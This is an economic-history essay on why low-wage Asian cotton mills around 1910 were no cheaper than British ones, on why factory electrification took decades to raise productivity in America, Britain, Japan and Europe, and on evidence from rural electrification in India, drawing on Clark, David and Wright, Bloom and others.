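Given the prices of labour, capital, plant and coal, India should have been able to make cloth for 39 per cent less than England, and China for 47 per cent less. At those costs, and with the longer hours of Chinese mills, $1 million invested in Shanghai would have grown to about $295 million in 20 years, compared with less than $5 million in Lancashire. Yet in 1911 Britain still had 81 per cent of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth, and the Lancashire industry had just expanded greatly.

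Differences in how much work each person did explain most of the puzzle. English wages were 6.4 times Indian wages, but an English worker tended about four times as many machines (2.04 loom-equivalents against 0.50). Indian mills therefore paid about $3.18 for the work that one English operative did for $5.00, an advantage of only 1.6 to 1. Replacing $0.78 with $3.18 in the calculation above raises India's relative cost from 0.61 to 0.91.

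| | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Wages for one English worker's load | Cost of making cloth, wages alone considered (England = 1) | Cost after allowing for load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
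| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

(Both cost columns also include local prices for plant, coal and capital.)

The corrected figures fit the trade of the period much better. After a further allowance for longer operating hours, Japan, India and China are the only countries in Clark's data with lower costs than Britain, and they were the only ones whose mills gave British exporters any competition. The corrected costs also imply a return of about 11 per cent in India, close to the average of about 10 per cent that Bombay mills earned between 1905 and 1914, while the uncorrected costs imply 19 per cent. But if Indian mills had a 9 per cent advantage, they should at least have held their home market, and according to Clark and Feenstra, India imported about $118 million more cotton cloth than it exported in 1910.

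### The explanations Clark rejected

The obvious explanation for crowded mills is that owners hired more people because people were cheap. Clark's answer is that extra workers are worth hiring, even at low wages, only if they save something else, such as machine time. Suppose that extra staff raise output per machine by a fraction u. The largest number of extra workers that could pay for themselves, for each worker in a British mill, is

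u × (1 + 0.23 × British wage / local wage)

where 0.23 is the ratio of interest on machinery to wages in Britain. If Chinese mills had got 15 per cent more out of each machine, this gives 0.15 × (1 + 0.23 × 5.00 / 0.54) = 0.47. They actually employed 3.25 extra workers for each British one, which is how Clark arrived at his ceiling of about 15 per cent of the difference. For India the answer is zero, because Indian mills got no extra output per machine at all. The staffing of simple jobs is further evidence. Taking full spools off a spinning frame (doffing) is a job where more hands do nothing for the machine's speed, and low-wage mills overstaffed it as heavily as everything else.

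Savings on cotton may explain some of the extra workers in Asian mills, but probably not all of them. Cheap short-fibred cotton makes weak yarn that breaks often and needs more people to mend it, and Asian mills did use poorer cotton for coarse yarn. Yet one Indian mill in the 1920s gave each worker only 260 spindles even on its finest yarn, although a British visitor thought it used better cotton than it needed. An American girl minded 1,000 to 1,400 spindles on similar yarn.

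Clark also thinks poor management was a small part of the problem, because owners could import managers along with the machines. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British, as were 77 of the 190 engineers and department heads. Clark and Feenstra report a similar pattern on India's railways, where Europeans and Anglo-Indians held almost all the skilled and supervisory posts, yet output per worker in 1914 was a third of the British level and a sixth of the American.

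Inexperience does not easily explain why Asian mill workers tended so few machines. The Asian industries were young, but so was the industry in the American South, which grew at 9.4 per cent a year between 1890 and 1910 by recruiting hill farmers who had never worked in a factory. Southern workers tended 2.65 loom-equivalents each, compared with 0.48 in China, where the industry grew at about the same rate.

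Clark uses evidence from migrants to argue against the remaining explanation, that something about the workers themselves, such as poor schooling or a poor childhood diet, limited what they could do. Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians made up 27.8 per cent of the workforce in the northern American mills, the most productive in the world, while mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine. If the difference arose because only the most energetic people emigrated, the Portuguese who went to Brazil should have done well too, but Brazilian mills got only about a third as much work from each operative as New England mills did. I think this is the best evidence in Clark's article that the limit came from the place rather than the workers.

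### Local culture

Clark rejected all of these and attributed the difference to "local culture". This was partly a name for whatever the other explanations did not account for, and he admitted that his sources did not let him say much more. He did have reports that workers refused to take on more machines. The same British visitor watched two spinning frames in a Bombay mill for three minutes without seeing a broken thread, yet the workers would not tend more than one side of a frame. In 1928 Bombay managers tried to increase the number of machines per worker and provoked a great strike.

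Only some of these reports describe a cultural preference for easy work. An American visitor thought higher earnings could not tempt Indian workers to take on more. But the British visitor wrote of another mill that "they will not take on more spindles except at full rate of wages", which sounds like ordinary bargaining over pay. Workers at the mill with the unbroken threads told him that so many men were looking for jobs that it would be unfair to mind more machines. Workers of any culture could reasonably insist on this in a city with high unemployment and little support for people out of work.

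Clark was reluctant to blame unions or bargaining, because weavers in different countries had the same dispute over different numbers of looms. Indian weavers resisted going from one loom to two, Russians from two to three, and British weavers from four to six. The number they resisted roughly matched the general wage level in each country, so he concluded that whatever held workers back affected the whole local labour force and not just the mills. This is a fair argument against blaming one union or one set of owners, but it doesn't exclude causes that operate across a whole country, including its labour laws and its number of unemployed.

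### Objections from Wilkins, Hanson and Gupta

Wilkins (1987), in *Efficiency and Management*, doubted that management was as easy to export as Clark supposed. British firms had trouble running businesses abroad, and a Bombay owner who hired a Lancashire manager did not get the experienced company he had worked for. She pointed to the Japanese firms that ran their own mills in China. Clark (1988), in *Can Management Develop the World?*, used the same mills to defend his position. One observer thought that the Japanese managed them almost exactly as they managed mills at home, yet in 1930 the mills had only about 40 spindles per worker, compared with about 200 in an average mill in the American South in 1912. This shows that Japanese managers did not bring Shanghai's mills up to American standards, but a better test of management would compare how many workers Japanese and Chinese owners needed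 in the same city to make the same yarn.

Hanson (1988), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed? A Traditional View*, defended the older position that Clark had tried to replace. He drew on the economist Theodore Schultz, who had argued that poor farmers use what little they have efficiently, and on Daniel Buchanan's 1934 study of Indian industry. Buchanan believed that Indian mills processing jute, the fibre used for sacks, got nearly as much output from each machine as British mills did and, after allowing for shifts, employed only a third more workers per machine. The case deserved an answer because jute goods were the only manufactures that India exported in any quantity.

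Clark replied in 1989 that the profits would have been impossible. If Indian jute workers had been that efficient, prices that gave Indian mills a 10 per cent return would have left British mills making a loss, even if their buildings and machines had cost nothing. British mills should then have closed long before 1912, but in the late 1920s they still made 186,000 tons a year, not far below the 217,000 tons of the late 1890s. Clark also cited a British test of 13 experienced weavers who each ran three looms in the same shed. The best got 93 per cent of the looms' possible output and the worst 70 per cent, so individual workers evidently mattered even when everything else was the same. Clark acknowledged that Howard Pack, in a 1987 study of textile productivity, gave much more weight to the substitution of cheap labour for capital.

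Gupta, in *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*, proposes two other explanations for India. Workers may have been too badly fed to work harder, or managers may have kept both wages and effort too low without realising that raising them together would be profitable. Clark had considered the first explanation and reported that Indian factory men weighed 105 pounds on average, against 132 for British artisans in 1878. But he thought that few mill jobs took strength and that, if food was the problem, owners could cheaply have fed their workers, as Japanese owners did. His argument holds only if Indian owners would have noticed such an opportunity and taken it, and under Gupta's second explanation they would not have. Wolcott and Clark (1999), in *Why Nations Fail*, defended the Bombay managers, who did well on everything the two could measure. However, old company records are a poor guide to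 how a mill was run from day to day, and the best evidence on that comes from a century later.

### A management trial in Indian mills

In 2008 a team of economists offered free consulting to 66 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai (formerly Bombay). Seventeen accepted. Most of the others said they didn't need help or couldn't spare the senior managers' time. The 17 firms had 28 plants, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The team chose 11 firms at random for the full programme. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, then four more months in the chosen firms' plants introducing 38 practices that most American, European and Japanese factories already followed. These included maintaining machines regularly, recording why looms broke down and keeping the floor clear.

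These were large firms by Indian standards, with about 270 employees each, but their management was basic. Almost a fifth of the workforce only checked and mended faulty cloth. The programme cut quality defects by about half and raised output by 9.4 per cent. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) put the productivity gain at 17 per cent in the first year. They had estimated 11 per cent in their 2011 working paper, so the exact figure is uncertain, as expected with so few firms. The plants also used computers more, to analyse the new records.

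The trial weakens Clark's assumption that owners would have spotted any cheap way to get more from their workers, which he used to dismiss several explanations. The Mumbai owners were missing profits of about $325,000 a year per plant. Many had never heard of the less common practices, and they did not believe that the familiar ones, such as recording defects, would pay. Some claimed that their quality was as good as that of other local firms, but those firms' quality was not high either. The trial also makes it harder to separate lazy workers from poor managers as explanations, since attendance and effort improved when managers introduced bonuses.

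But a 17 per cent gain is small next to a fourfold gap. An Indian mill of 1910 would have needed about nine such gains, compounded, to reach the British level. The comparison is loose, because Clark counted machines per worker and the trial measured productivity more broadly. Five months of advice can't correct everything wrong with a firm, so the full effect of management could be considerably larger. On the other hand, the Mumbai firms may have been unusually badly run. All 17 were family-owned, and Bloom and colleagues think that barriers to entry and growth protected badly run firms from competition. Bombay's mills before 1914 had many British managers and had to compete with British cloth subject to a duty of only 3.5 per cent. I think the trial is good evidence that Clark should have included management in his explanation, but weak evidence that it was the largest factor.

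The improvements were also hard to keep. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. They were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

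### Japan and India after 1910

In 1910 the Japanese and Indian cotton industries were in nearly the same position. Wages differed by two cents a week, both countries bought British machines, and the average worker in each tended about half a loom-equivalent. But Japanese mills ran far longer, about 6,500 hours a year against 3,700 in India and 2,800 in England, so their owners got more use from each machine. Figures in Clark and Feenstra show that the two industries diverged widely over the next 25 years.

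| | Output per worker, Bombay | Output per worker, Japan | Bombay's gross profit on fixed capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–09 | 100 | 100 | 6% |
| 1915–19 | 99 | 135 | 7% |
| 1925–29 | 91 | 180 | 0% |
| 1935–39 | 106 | 281 | 2% |

(Each country's output per worker is set at 100 in 1905–09.)

Clark and Feenstra say the Japanese did this with the same machinery as the Indians. That is less true of the later years, when Japanese firms were building their own automatic looms, but Japan was already well ahead by 1919. Japanese competition then wiped out Bombay's profits, and the industry there began to shrink.

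This weakens the cultural explanation. If local culture kept Japanese workers at half a loom-equivalent each in 1910, that culture either changed very fast or was never a firm limit. General wage levels can't explain why the two countries diverged, because they started with the same wages.

Trade policy is another possible explanation, since Britain refused to protect Indian mills and taxed their output to cancel out even the small import duty. *Labour relations & textiles* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017) cites Susan Wolcott's estimate that if Indian mills had made all the cloth India imported between 1921 and 1938, the industry would have reached its 1938 size by 1927, but in 1938 it would have been at most 8 per cent larger than it was. Some historians think tariffs would have helped more if they had come earlier. Even so, a tariff would have given Indian mills more customers but no obvious reason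 to raise output per worker.

In *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence*, a long essay, the pseudonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus (2017) attributes the divergence mainly to labour relations. Indian mill workers could strike against heavier workloads, and the colonial government did not act on the mill owners' behalf. In Japan, repression of labour amounted to an industrial policy. Japanese mills also relied on young women who lived in company dormitories, left when they married, and were presumably in a weak position to resist. This explanation fits the timing better than culture does. It treats the workers' refusals in Bombay as a result of bargaining power, which differs between countries and can change within a decade. It also makes plain the harm to workers behind Japan's success.

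Figures from Bombay offer some support for this. Output per worker rose by 14 per cent between the late 1920s and the early 1930s, after profits had vanished and owners had begun to press for larger workloads. Part of that rise was probably recovery from the 1928 strike.

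## Electric motors in American, British, German, French and Japanese factories

Indian owners could copy a British cotton mill and get one that worked, but copying an old design was less useful for the first factories with electric motors, because owners put the motors into buildings designed for steam power. American manufacturers began to drive machinery with motors in about 1883, and by 1929 motors supplied 78 per cent of the power. Productivity in American factories hardly responded until after the First World War, when it rose at a record rate. Britain, Germany, France and Japan electrified their factories later, with mixed results.

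### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines and, through holes in the ceiling, to the floors above. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Long shafts wasted more power than short ones, so it made sense to keep every machine near the engine. A History News Network article on the economic historian Paul David's work describes factories stacked on many floors around the engine.

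The earliest electrified factories replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but work on the floors above went on as before.

During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. At General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Other owners then got rid of the shafts and put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive.

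| Arrangement | Where machines could stand | What a breakdown stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One engine or large motor | In rows along shafts that ran through the building | A whole room or factory |
| Group drive | In rows along a short shaft, in any part of the building | One department |
| Unit drive | Anywhere | One machine |

Devine shows that group drive already let owners shut down one department while the rest of the factory ran, and that this was the main source of its energy savings. David and Wright credit this advantage to unit drive. Group drive also gave architects some freedom. In 1897 a Connecticut company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have made it very awkward to drive the machines with belts from a central shaft.

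Under group drive, machines that shared a shaft still had to stand beside it, even if the work had to travel back and forth between them. Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, so the owner could arrange the machines in the order the product passed through them. The roof no longer had to carry shafts, so it could be lighter, and overhead cranes could move freely beneath it. Wires carried power across a wide floor with little loss, so there was no longer much reason to stack floors around an engine, and single-storey factories became practical.

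The energy savings were minor compared with the gains in output. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so total costs fell by less than 1 per cent. In 1901 an engineering professor, Francis Crocker, reported that electric driving often raised production by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses. Much of this evidence comes from engineers and equipment sellers speaking at technical meetings, so it probably describes good cases rather than typical ones.

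Unit drive was also expensive. A motor driving a group of machines had to meet only their average demand, plus a margin, while under unit drive each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

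### The American surge of the 1920s

American factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. If capital has a weight of one third, total factor productivity rose by a factor of

1.64 / (1.08^(1/3) × 0.95^(2/3)) = 1.65

or about 5 per cent a year. David and Wright, using a slightly different measure, put growth at 5.3 per cent a year in that decade, compared with 0.2 per cent in the decade before. Electricity's share of factory power meanwhile rose from just over 50 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

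David and Wright think electrification and faster productivity growth were connected, partly because the improvement was so widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had done exceptionally well in the previous decade. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 groups, after falling in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It rose more in industries that had electrified more.

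Newer figures make the surge look somewhat smaller. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) replaced the data that David and Wright had used and found slower productivity growth in the American economy between 1899 and 1941, though the growth was still spread broadly across industries. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports estimates by David and by Bakker and colleagues that electrification accounted for only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

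*Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989) uses the delay of almost 40 years to argue that economists should be patient about computers too. David's explanation for the delay, which he developed with Wright, starts with the fact that old factories were still worth running. Suppose, with invented figures, that an existing steam-driven factory costs $100 a week to run, while an electrified one would cost $80, plus $30 in interest and depreciation on the new building and motors. The owner of the old factory would save money by keeping it, since $100 is less than $110. But someone without a factory must pay for a building either way. If a new steam-driven factory added $25 a week in interest and depreciation, it would cost $125 in all, so the electrified one would be the better choice. Unit drive therefore spread mainly through new construction, and the 1920s were a good decade for investment.

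Owners also had to wait for cheap power. In 1909 manufacturers bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their motor capacity and generated the rest themselves. By 1919 they bought it for 57 per cent, as large regional power stations grew and their prices fell. This helped small firms most, because many of them could not afford a generator and had been renting space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft.

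The other half of David and Wright's explanation is about labour. More than a million Europeans a year had migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this, and new laws in the early 1920s ended it. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and tried harder to keep them. David and Wright think this suited electrified factories, where one careless worker could hold up a fast-moving line and a worker with his own motor had more control over his machine.

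They offer some evidence that productivity gains came from more than replacing expensive workers with machines. Output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together, whereas replacement alone should have raised output per worker most where output per unit of capital did worst. This fits their account, but cheap power, expensive labour and an investment boom all arrived within a few years of each other, so it is impossible to tell from American figures alone how much each contributed.

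### Britain and Japan according to David and Wright

Manufacturing wages rose just as fast in Britain, by about 4.5 per cent a year between 1913 and 1924 after adjusting for wholesale prices. But electricity took longer to become cheap there. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the war, and grew faster after 1929 than before. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of industries. David and Wright see this as the same pattern as in America, occurring later in Britain as the grid arrived. They also argue that Britain caught up quickly because a follower can adopt a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

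Even so, British growth was well under half the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that Britain lacked two complementary assets. American managers had long experience of running factories profitably while paying high wages. American high schools were also producing graduates who could read instructions, do arithmetic and adapt to new routines, while British apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. Both suggestions are plausible, but Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these problems from those of poor training.

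In Japan, small motors brought machinery to workshops that had never used steam. Among weaving firms, a steam engine made sense only for large ones, while electric motors gave small and large firms about the same rate of return. In the 1920s, after a Swedish cartel had driven Japanese matches out of foreign markets, two large new companies tried to dominate the market at home. Small match factories survived by installing German-designed machines that small motors could drive. By 1930 Japan, which had fewer old steam-driven factories to slow the change, had switched its factories to electricity more completely than the United States had.

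The economist Ryoshin Minami estimated that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s, compared with 2.2 per cent in each of the periods before and after. This looks like the American surge on a smaller scale. Older estimates put growth in the 1920s below that of the surrounding years, but David and Wright prefer Minami's because he adjusted for working hours and for how fully firms used their equipment.

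### A comparison of five countries

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compiled figures on electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. For most of the interwar period, American workers used about three times as much as European workers. The other countries reached the 1907 American level in the early 1920s and the 1920 American level in the mid-1930s.

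This contradicts David and Wright, who wrote that by the end of the 1930s the spread of electric power in British manufacturing "essentially matched" the American level. The two pairs of economists were probably measuring different things. A workshop whose only machine is a sewing machine with a tiny motor is fully electrified but uses very little electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that electricity had spread widely in Britain while use per worker stayed low.

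The American lead has been attributed mainly to cheap coal and oil. In 1935 British manufacturers paid about 1.65 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 50 per cent more than American manufacturers. Relative to electricity, labour was also at least twice as expensive in the United States as in Britain, Germany, France or Japan, so American owners had more reason to replace workers with electric power.

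Electricity use per worker is an imperfect measure of the change David and Wright described, though. They thought the gains came from rearranging the factory, and according to Devine, unit drive used less energy than group drive, so an owner who switched to unit drive could produce more while using less power. A country with many aluminium smelters would score high on electricity per worker even if its engineering workshops still ran their machines from belts.

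The five countries' productivity records are hard to fit to a single pattern. The table combines estimates from the 2014 paper with some from Ristuccia and Solomou's earlier paper, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002).

| | Earlier growth in output per factory worker, % a year | Later growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9 (1900–13) | 5 (1920–29) |
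| Britain | 1.3 (1870–1913) | 1.5 (1913–29), 2.5 (1929–37) |
| Japan | 0.9 (1896–1927) | 3.1 (1927–38) |
| Germany | 2.1 (1886–1913) | 2.8 (1925–38) |
| France | Under 1 (1872–1911) | About double in the 1920s, then stagnant |

American productivity had long moved in swings of about 20 years, and the 1920s were partly an upswing. Once Ristuccia and Solomou removed these swings, the lasting improvement was fairly mild. Britain, Germany and France followed similar paths in electricity use, but their productivity growth differed. Britain's improved through the whole period, France's improved for a decade and then stopped, and Germany's increased too little to distinguish from normal variation. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that electrification brought no general gain in productivity.

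The Japanese figures also differ from Minami's. Output per worker grew by only 0.4 per cent a year between 1916 and 1927, and the big improvement came afterwards. Minami measured total factor productivity and corrected for hours, so both sets of figures could be right, but it is risky to rely heavily on the timing of Japan's surge.

### Electricity use in 108 British industries

If electricity raised productivity in many trades at once, the industries that adopted it fastest should have improved most. Ristuccia and Solomou tested this with British census data on 108 industries in 1930 and 1935. Electricity was spreading, since its use grew faster than output in 79 of them. But the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22. Differences in the growth of electricity use can therefore account for about 5 per cent of the differences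 in productivity growth (0.22 squared).

The census had no figures for capital, so they could not calculate total factor productivity directly. Instead they subtracted the contributions of labour and electricity from the growth of output:

residual = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.1 × electricity growth

If an industry's output grew by 20 per cent, its labour by 5 per cent and its electricity use by 40 per cent, its residual is 20 − (0.7 × 5) − (0.1 × 40) = 12.5 per cent. Across the 108 industries, this residual had a fairly strong correlation of 0.57 with the growth of electricity use. But the residual includes the effect of new machinery, and most new machinery was electric. To allow for that, Ristuccia and Solomou treated electricity as a stand-in for all investment and raised its weight from 0.1 to 0.3. This reduces the residual in the example to 4.5 per cent and the correlation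 across industries to 0.39.

None of these correlations is a very good test of David and Wright's claim. Subtracting a larger multiple of electricity growth tends to lower the correlation with electricity growth, whether or not the claim is true. But a factory with more orders uses more power and also produces more per worker, which would raise the correlation even if motors did not improve efficiency. Five years during a slump is also a short time to see the results of rebuilding a factory. And David and Wright's American evidence linked electrification to output per unit of capital, which no one could check with the British census.

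The figures show that electricity use was a poor guide to which British industries would become more productive in the short run. This makes it harder to use the theory of general-purpose technologies to make predictions.

### Explaining the exceptions afterwards

In 2002 Ristuccia and Solomou had supported the theory. Using similar figures for the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, they concluded that electricity could "persuasively explain" the growth of productivity between the wars. Britain and Japan had electrified 10 to 15 years after the United States, and their productivity had improved later too. They thought Germany would have followed the same pattern without hyperinflation, depression and a heavily regulated economy. By 2014 they had added France and the 108 industries, and they counted the German result against the theory.

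The theory of general-purpose technologies predicts that productivity will eventually surge, sometimes after an initial slowdown. Britain's productivity began to improve in the 1920s, when its factories still used far less electricity than American ones. That seems too early for the theory, but a supporter can answer that later adopters learn quickly. Germany's productivity did not clearly improve, which a supporter can blame on its economic crises. Each answer may be correct, but nobody could have used the theory in 1920 to forecast how much factory productivity would grow in Germany or France, or when.

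The same results loosely support the idea that a technology's effects depend on its setting, since three European countries with similar electricity use had very different records. But France stagnated in the 1930s while it stayed on the gold standard, which would have hurt French factories whatever powered them. A fall in national productivity therefore does not show that motors had become less useful. Comparing factories and cities within one country gives better evidence, because the firms shared the same currency, tariffs and slumps.

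### Factories near cheap power

Damron used state records on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. He compared each mill with itself over time and found that mills became more productive when they electrified. They also used more capital and energy, but this explained little of the rise in output per worker. They did not switch to better products or add night shifts, two other benefits that writers have attributed to electricity. A better arrangement of the work is the obvious remaining explanation, although Damron's data cover workers, power and output but not floor plans.

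He also found that factories with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water wheels, presumably because a mill that had already paid for its dam got its power almost free. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, who probably found it harder to borrow. Being close to a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

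*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used that last obstacle to test whether the long delay was unavoidable. It studied American cities between 1890 and 1940, comparing industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification with industries that had needed little. If cheap electricity mattered, the first group should have pulled ahead of the second by more near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere. This design rules out explanations that apply to a whole city, such as a good harbour, or to a whole industry, such as a new kind of machine.

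Industries with high power needs had begun to pull ahead near hydroelectric plants by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a plant had added about 10 per cent to their productivity growth, relative to industries with low power needs. Factories also reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that David described. The delay was therefore real nationally, but much of it was spent waiting for cheap power rather than for owners to learn how to use it.

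This is stronger evidence for a missing complement than the national comparisons, because the researchers specified the complement in advance and could measure who had it. Old buildings and poor training may still matter, since cheap power also makes it worthwhile to replace an old factory sooner.

Workers' share of the proceeds fell in both American studies. In North Carolina, electrified factories paid higher wages on average, but the best-paid workers gained most. Near hydroelectric plants, industries with small firms used cheap power to produce more and hired more people, while industries with large firms became more productive without adding workers. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition, so they could keep their prices up and take the savings as profit.

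## Electricity in Indian and African villages

The effect of electricity is easier to isolate in Indian and Kenyan villages than in comparisons of national productivity, which could not separate the effect of electric motors from that of wages, tariffs and slumps. In India, a population rule decided which villages qualified for power, and in Kenya, researchers randomly assigned discounts on connections. In both countries, electricity by itself changed little within a few years. But in one part of India, it arrived during a boom in demand for a local crop, and many villagers there left farm work.

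### India's cut-off at 300 people

In 2005 India's government began a programme called RGGVY to connect more than 100,000 villages without electricity and improve the supply in over 300,000 others. By 2011 it had spent about $5.45 billion and connected 17.5 million households. In the first wave of districts, a village qualified only if at least one of its neighbourhoods had 300 people or more in the 2001 census.

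A village of 295 people is much like a village of 305, except that only the larger one qualified. If income rises gradually with village size but jumps at 300, the programme is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In its simplest form they fit

outcome = a + b × E + c × (P − 300) + d × E × (P − 300)

where P is the village's population and E is 1 if it qualifies and 0 if it does not. The terms with c and d allow for gradual change on either side of the cut-off, and b is the jump. The method would fail if villages could choose their side of the line, or if another programme used the same line. Neither seems likely here. The census came four years before the programme was announced, and Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, know of no other Indian programme with a threshold of 300.

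They applied the method to villages with a single neighbourhood. They also compared all villages in first-wave districts with those in other districts, most of which joined the programme later. The second comparison covers villages of every size, but it assumes the two groups of districts would otherwise have developed in the same way.

Electricity use did increase. Among villages just above the cut-off that would otherwise have had no power for businesses, about 1 in 13 got it. Satellite images also show eligible villages becoming brighter at night after 2005. In the comparison of districts, the programme connected about 1 in 7 households that had lacked power.

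Three to five years later, people's spending had hardly changed. Burlig and Preonas can rule out an increase of more than 2 per cent at the cut-off and more than 8 per cent in the comparison of districts. They also found no clear effect at the cut-off on jobs, the number of firms or school enrolment.

These averages include many villages that gained no extra power, since 91 per cent of villages just below the cut-off already had some household electricity. To estimate the effect of going from no power to a typical supply, the two economists divided the change in spending by the change in electricity. For villages of about 300 people, the estimated effect was slightly negative, and they could rule out a gain of more than 26 per cent. For larger villages, with a median of about 2,100 people, they estimated that spending roughly doubled, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect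 could be anything from a 40 per cent fall to a tripling.

### Why larger villages had higher returns

Burlig and Preonas also calculated the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which 20 years of benefits would just repay the cost. They measured the benefit as the value of electricity to households beyond what they paid for it. Public projects usually need a return of 10 to 12 per cent to count as worthwhile.

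| Village population | Return | Return where power is more reliable | Cost per household, rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | Below 0% | 32,200 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 13% | 11,200 |
| 2,000 | 33% | 75% | 6,700 |

(More reliable means at least ten hours of power a day. The last column assumes five people per household.)

The last column follows from the programme's cost limits, which were 1.8 million rupees for each village plus 2,200 for each household. A village of 300 people has about 60 households to share the fixed cost, while a village of 2,000 has about 400. Newly connected households in larger villages used only about a third more electricity than those in smaller ones. Most of the difference in returns therefore comes from the cost of reaching each household, and would exist even if every household gained equally from a connection.

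Other results do suggest that larger villages could do more with electricity. In villages of more than 3,000 people, the programme raised the number of firms by 10 per cent and their employment by 9 per cent, while firms in smaller villages did not grow. In villages of 2,000 people, the return was also much higher where power was more reliable, but this was not the case in villages of 1,000. Electricity's value may depend on something that larger villages have, such as customers, roads or skilled workers, but village size alone does not show which.

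### The guar boom

*Fracking, Farmers, and Rural Electrification in India* (Fetter and Usmani, working paper 2020, published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2024) tested one complement to electricity, a sudden demand for something villagers could make.

Guar is a hardy bean grown mostly in the dry north-west of India, traditionally as a vegetable and animal feed. Its seeds yield a gum that thickens the fluid used in fracking, in which drillers pump water, sand and chemicals underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. Fracked wells produced less than 7 per cent of American natural gas in 2000 and 67 per cent in 2015. India grows about 80 per cent of the world's guar. The price of guar rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between 2007 and 2012.

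The boom overlapped with the first wave of the electricity programme. Fetter and Usmani studied 7,655 villages of 250 to 350 people and measured the jump at the cut-off separately for guar districts and the rest of India. The table shows the results from the 2011 census.

| Change at the cut-off, as percentage points of village population | Guar districts | Rest of India |
|---|---|---|
| Non-farm workers | +6.1 | +0.5* |
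| Farm workers | −7.6 | −1.2 |
| All workers | −0.6* | −0.8* |

(An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero. Each row comes from a separate calculation, so the rows do not add up exactly.)

In a guar village of 300 people, eligibility for electricity was associated with about 18 more non-farm workers. The average village in the whole sample had 24. The proportional increase was largest among women. In villages outside the guar group, the only detectable effect was a small fall in farm work. The total number of people working did not change in either group, so in the short run villagers changed jobs rather than joining the workforce.

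Eligibility for electricity added 6.1 percentage points to non-farm work where demand had risen and only 0.5 where it had not. This comparison is a direct test of complementarity, like the earlier one of the machine's value in reorganised and unreorganised workshops.

The test needs two natural experiments because either one alone would leave an obvious objection. If researchers had only compared the effect of electricity in prosperous and poor districts, better schools or more competent officials might have explained why it did more in the prosperous ones. The guar boom came from American drilling, which was unrelated to the prospects of particular Indian villages, and the population rule had nothing to do with guar. Fetter and Usmani could therefore compare similar villages that were and weren't eligible under the rule, both where demand had risen and where it had not.

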